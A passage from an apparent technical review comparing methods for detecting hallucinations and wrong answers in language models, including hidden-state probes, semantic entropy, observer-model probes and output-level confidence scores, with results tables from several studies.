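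Probes could in principle also detect errors that the model repeats with confidence. A true and a false answer with the same output distribution can still have different hidden states, and a probe trained on right and wrong answers could learn to tell them apart.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to get the benefit of ten samples from a single hidden state. They built their training data as follows:

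1. The model answers a question with greedy decoding, and the researchers save its hidden state at one layer and one token.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, and they compute the discrete semantic entropy of these answers.
3. A cut-off turns the entropy into a label, "high" or "low".
4. Logistic regression learns to predict the label from the saved hidden state.

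After training, the probe needs only one answer per question. Kossen and colleagues also trained probes on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so these probes need no answer.

The cut-off $\gamma$ is the value that makes each of the two groups as uniform as possible:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma}\left[\sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{H_j\ge\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2\right]$$

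Here $H_j$ is the semantic entropy of question $j$, and the bars mark the average of each group. Take six questions with entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 1.61, 2.16 and 2.30. A cut between 0.50 and 1.61 gives a total of 0.40, while a cut between 1.61 and 2.16 gives 1.47. The first cut has the lower total, so the first three questions get the label "low". None of these steps uses a reference answer, so developers can train the probe on any questions they have.

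For short answers, the probes predicted the label with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. Probes that read only the question did slightly worse. Some of the highest scores came from BioASQ, the only dataset with many yes-or-no questions. These questions allow few different answers, so a probe can predict low entropy just by detecting the question type.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the probes respond to uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave the model the supporting passages that they had previously left out of the TriviaQA questions. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates of the chance of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

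The researchers then used the semantic entropy probes to detect wrong answers and compared them with *correctness probes*, which are trained directly on labels of right and wrong answers. On familiar datasets, the average difference in AUROC was less than 0.03 in either direction. On new datasets, the semantic entropy probes had the higher AUROC in all six comparisons, by between 0.022 and 0.105. It isn't clear whether each probe was trained on three datasets or one, because the paper describes the split both ways. Semantic entropy, naive entropy and P(True), which all used ten extra sampled answers, did slightly better than the probes.

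Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to predict from a hidden state than correctness is, because semantic entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world and on noisy labels. In support of this, their probes predicted high semantic entropy better than the correctness probes predicted correctness. A correctness probe may also learn which subjects the model does badly on in one dataset, which doesn't help it predict correctness in another.

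Probes trained to predict semantic entropy can also miss consistent errors. If a model repeats the same falsehood in all ten samples, the training label is "low", so even a perfect probe would rate the error as safe.

### Both kinds of detector on 17 datasets

Farquhar and colleagues' probe was weaker than semantic entropy, but they trained it on only 400 questions per dataset. For their *OpenHalDet* benchmark, Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset to train the methods that need training and kept 20% for testing. They tested eight methods that use internal states. The table shows four of them, followed by three output-level scores, with AUROCs averaged over the 17 datasets.

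| Method | Learns from | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | labelled answers | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND | hidden states, unsupervised | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy probe | semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| CCS | pairs of hidden states | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model judges its own answer | nothing | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
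| Perplexity | nothing | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | nothing | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On each model, the best method based on internal states beat the best output-level score by 0.04 to 0.06. The margin is modest, considering that SAPLMA had labelled answers from the same dataset and the output-level scores had none. Access to internal states alone isn't enough to beat output-level scores, since CCS did worse than perplexity on every model.

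The advantage also depended on the task. On requests to call software tools, SAPLMA had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.66 to 0.83 for perplexity. On multilingual multiple-choice questions, perplexity did better for both Llama models.

One result conflicts with the findings of Kossen and colleagues. On Llama 3.1 8B, the semantic entropy probe beats the semantic entropy it is trained to predict by 0.18. A probe can improve on a noisy estimate from five samples by learning which kinds of question usually have high entropy, but a gap this large may mean that one of the two methods differs from its original version. The data may also contain an error, because perplexity and length-normalised entropy have identical AUROCs for Qwen3 8B in four of the eight task categories, although only the entropy uses extra samples.

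### What hidden states add to everything else

Comparing a probe with one output-level score at a time can't show whether the probe adds anything new. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) therefore combined several kinds of output information in one classifier and measured how much adding a hidden state improved it.

The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-recall task, the model reads about an attack technique or a software weakness and has to give its identifier in ATT&CK or CWE, two public catalogues. An answer counts as wrong only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counts as right. The task therefore tests the detection of invented identifiers, not of mistakes in general. The other task is multiple choice.

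The combined baseline has five parts:

- the identifier or option letter that the model gave
- surface features, such as the length of the answer
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities, entropy and agreement among six answers, plus stated confidence in the open-recall task
- the prompt

A separate logistic regression turns each part into a score, and a final regression combines the five scores. The hidden state adds a sixth score, with everything else unchanged. Li, Ma and Wang chose in advance to take the hidden state from a layer about 70% of the way through the model.

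| Model and task | Output side | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The hidden state alone was a much better detector on open recall than on multiple choice, but it added far less to the baseline on open recall, partly because that baseline had almost no room to improve. The gains are more similar as shares of the baseline's distance from a perfect AUROC, at 14% for both models on open recall, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice.

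The open-recall baseline is also unusually strong because the same identifiers appear in the training and test data, so a classifier can memorise which ones are fake. This wouldn't apply to most hallucinations. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifier had an AUROC of 0.9826, well above that of the hidden state. In a related test, about 94% of the test statements had exact copies in the training data. Li, Ma and Wang accept that their data can't show how well the detectors would work on identifiers that weren't in the training data.

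On the multiple-choice questions, probabilities and agreement between samples contributed most of the predictive value on the output side. For Qwen, removing them from the baseline lowered its AUROC from 0.820 to 0.568, because the text and the prompt alone are weak predictors of whether an option is right. Adding the hidden state to this weakened baseline raised its AUROC to 0.825. The hidden state and these output signals can therefore largely replace each other. Adding the hidden state to a baseline that already includes the output signals raises AUROC by 0.029, and adding the output signals to one that already includes the hidden state raises it by 0.024.

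The gain also shrinks as the baseline improves. Qwen usually answered with a single letter, but Llama wrote explanations with a median length of 886 characters. When Llama's baseline used the full explanation as well as the chosen option, its AUROC rose to 0.769 and the gain from the hidden state fell from 0.060 to 0.039. The gain depends on the classifier too. With a small neural network in place of logistic regression, the hidden state added only 0.0045 to Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, which is compatible with no gain. A different layer or a better probe might add more than these experiments found.

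This baseline was trained on labelled answers, unlike perplexity or semantic entropy. A developer who has labels and logprobs but not the model's weights could train the same kind of classifier, and on these tasks it would score within 0.002 to 0.060 of the version that uses hidden states.

### Finding the false part of a long answer

A probe can score each name or claim in a long answer as the model writes it. According to *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026), Obeso and colleagues (2025) used linear probes this way to detect factual hallucinations about individual entities, such as people or places. They also trained small adapters to make the errors easier to detect, with a penalty for changing the text the model would write.

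Semantic entropy takes much more computation than a probe. In Farquhar and colleagues' test on generated biographies, it required 18 extra answers per claim, which the model could generate only after finishing the biography. A probe needs one weighted sum per token, on hidden states that the model has already computed. It can also flag a false name before the model bases further claims on it.

Training a probe on entities requires finer labels than training one on short answers, because someone has to mark which names in a text are false instead of giving each answer a single label.

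### Probes on new tasks

In use, detectors will be given questions unlike any in a training set, and both output-level scores and probes can be less useful on them. Probes, unlike output-level scores, need training, so they can also fail because they learned a pattern that doesn't hold outside their training data.

Li, Ma and Wang report that in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2025), probes carried over to new datasets only slightly better than a baseline based on output logits. Mrykhin and Malykh found almost no transfer in Gemma 3 12B between three very different datasets, TriviaQA (trivia), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Linear probes trained on two of them had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.57 on the third.

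Mrykhin and Malykh also tested a stronger kind of probe, which adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. The vectors change how the model processes the text, which can make errors easier to read from its hidden state. On TriviaQA with Qwen3 32B, the added vectors raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868. The method did not transfer reliably to new datasets, where its AUROC with Gemma was only 0.52 to 0.63.

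Code allows a more controlled test because researchers can change the programming language while keeping the problems the same. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), Campos, Klassert and Ulges had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs per problem, then asked each model whether each of its programs was correct. The output-level signal is the probability of "Yes", much like P(True), and the probe uses the hidden state at the same point. The table shows AUROCs for predicting whether the program passes its tests. The last two columns involve two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (competition problems) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries).

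| Model and signal | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.650 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.656 | 0.697 |
| gpt-oss, probability of "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.648 | 0.721 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.575 | 0.690 |

The probe outperformed the probability of "Yes" by 0.12 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.16 for gpt-oss when tested in the language it was trained on. In a new language, its lead fell to 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder, which was not statistically significant, and to almost zero for gpt-oss. When the benchmark changed, the probability of "Yes" did as well as the probe or better in all four cases.

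Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model's yes-or-no verdict was right. To find a small part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, they copied part of the state for one program into the computation for another and trained on many such swaps. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on only this part had an AUROC of 0.728 in new languages, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe and 0.643 for the probability of the verdict. The improvement did not carry over consistently to gpt-oss or to new benchmarks.

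They also measured agreement among samples by how widely the programs' hidden states spread out. This spread had an AUROC of 0.504 for predicting whether Qwen3-Coder could solve a LiveCodeBench problem, while the average probability of "Yes" over the same programs had an AUROC of 0.877. The spread may partly reflect different ways of writing a correct program, which would not affect a comparison of the programs' outputs.

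### Error, difficulty or a cue in the dataset

A probe with a high AUROC may have learned to recognise errors, or it may have learned which questions are hard. In the earlier example of two combined datasets, a probe that can only tell easy questions from hard ones can have an AUROC of 0.81 without using any information about the particular answer.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. On 444 LiveCodeBench problems, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests, before the model had written any code.

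Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, so Di Cicco checked how much of the result depended on length. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657. After he removed its linear effect from every number in the hidden state, the probe still scored 0.842. Length therefore explains only a small part of the result, but it was the only cue to difficulty he tested. The problems are labelled easy, medium or hard, and a probe that had learned to recognise these levels would also score well after the correction for length.

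Campos and colleagues separated probes' ability to judge individual programs from their ability to judge problem difficulty by comparing programs written for the same problem. In new languages, AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs, but only from 0.58 to 0.64 within a problem. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem did about as well across all programs (0.891) as one also given the code (0.895). The code made more difference for gpt-oss. The probe given the code scored 0.781 within problems, so it used some information about individual programs, but its score fell to 0.623 in new languages.

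Semantic entropy has the same limitation, since it gives one score per question and can't rank different answers to it. Recognising difficult questions is still useful because it lets a system decide which ones to send to a human or check with a search. But it can't help choose the best of ten answers to the same question, and it isn't evidence that the model has detected an error in its answer.

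Other cues come from the dataset rather than the question's difficulty, such as the yes-or-no questions in BioASQ and the repeated identifiers in the cybersecurity data. Dubanowska and colleagues also traced high scores on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation. A flexible classifier learns such patterns more easily, and a high score on held-out questions from the same dataset doesn't rule out that it relies on them, because those questions can contain the same patterns.

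Changing the model's computation is a stronger test than prediction, but it can identify a part of the hidden state that controls the model's answer without indicating whether that answer is correct. At some layers of gpt-oss, Campos and colleagues could copy a small part of the hidden state and produce the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. Yet in new languages, a probe on that part predicted whether the verdict was right barely above chance (AUROC 0.52 to 0.58), no better than a probe on a random part of the same size.

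### Reading the answer with a second model

Probing the answering model is impossible when its provider keeps the weights private. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) instead probe a separate open-weight model, the *observer*, which reads the finished answer but generates no text. They average the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens and apply logistic regression to the result.

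The probes are meant to detect claims that a set of retrieved passages doesn't support, so a true statement that is missing from the passages counts as a hallucination, and a falsehood copied from them doesn't. The researchers trained the probes on 15,090 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth and tested them on 2,700 others. The answers came from six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The probe's AUROC was 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Asking the same observers whether part of the answer lacked support gave AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains information that the verdict does not. But the gap also reflects training, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples and the observers were asked the question without any. They also tried only one wording of the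 question.

Pooling answers from different models made the task easier, because the models' error rates ranged from 9% to 56%. The best probe's AUROC averaged 0.857 when calculated separately for each of the six models, and it was 0.811 on GPT-4's answers. Leaving a model out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02, so a developer could probably switch to a similar answering model without retraining the probe.

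The probes' performance fell further on new kinds of text. On HaluEval, another set of hallucination tests, they reached 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, but 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. RAGTruth contains summaries but no dialogue, so having the same type of task in the training data did not prevent the loss on summaries.

Mrykhin and Malykh tested whether a probe on one model could detect hallucinations in another model's answers to TriviaQA questions, with no passages to check the answers against. They trained each probe on its own model's answers, then applied it to answers from the other models. Each probe generally did best on its own model's answers. But for a given set of answers, the best probe was usually the one on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, even when a smaller model had written them.

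An observer model has no access to the answering model's uncertainty, but it can compare the answer with the passages or with what it learned in training. A larger model has learned more. The success of probes on the observer's hidden states therefore doesn't show that the answering model represented its own error. These probes are closer to a trained fact-checker than to a measure of confidence. They can detect a falsehood that the answering model repeats every time, unless the observer has learned it too.

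### Cost, access and labels

The table compares what each approach requires once a developer has built it.

| Method | Access | Extra work for each answer | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | logprobs | almost none | none |
| P(True) | logprobs | one short pass through the model | none, or a few solved examples |
| Sampling consistency or semantic entropy | text only | about 5 to 10 further answers, and comparing them | none |
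| Trained classifier on output signals | text and logprobs | almost none, or about 5 further answers | labelled answers |
| Correctness probe | weights of the answering model | almost none | labelled answers |
| Semantic entropy probe | weights of the answering model | almost none | about 10 samples per question, no labels |
| Probe on an observer | text, and weights of a second model | one pass through the second model | labelled answers |

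In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, the observer took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on an A100 graphics processor, depending on the observer's size. That is slow compared with reading a stored hidden state, but far faster than generating several new answers.

A semantic entropy probe needs sampling during training but not during use. Training it on 2,000 questions with ten samples each takes 20,000 generations, as many as semantic entropy would need for 2,000 users' questions. After users have asked that many questions, the probe saves ten generations on each new one. The saving is smaller if the developer often updates the model, because a new version has different hidden states and needs a new probe.

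Hidden-state probes are also sensitive to technical details that hardly matter for a method based on text. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran an observer at a different numerical precision than in training, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. The number of labels also matters, because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions. With default settings, a probe on the full state of the largest observer ranked its 15,090 training answers almost perfectly, but its AUROC on the test answers was 0.80. Reducing the state to 512 dimensions raised the test AUROC to 0.89, and a stronger penalty on large weights worked at least as well.

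Developers can save computation by running a fast detector on every answer and a slower one only on the doubtful cases. Rathmayr and colleagues tried this with their probes and LettuceDetect, a text classifier that marks unsupported passages in an answer. The combination ranked answers better than LettuceDetect alone, but it was worse at separating them with a single cut-off, because some scores came from one detector and some from the other. Averaging the two scores for every answer raised the AUROC from 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone to 0.924. A system that uses a probe to decide which questions to resample would have the same problem with cut-offs unless it first put the two kinds of score on a common scale.
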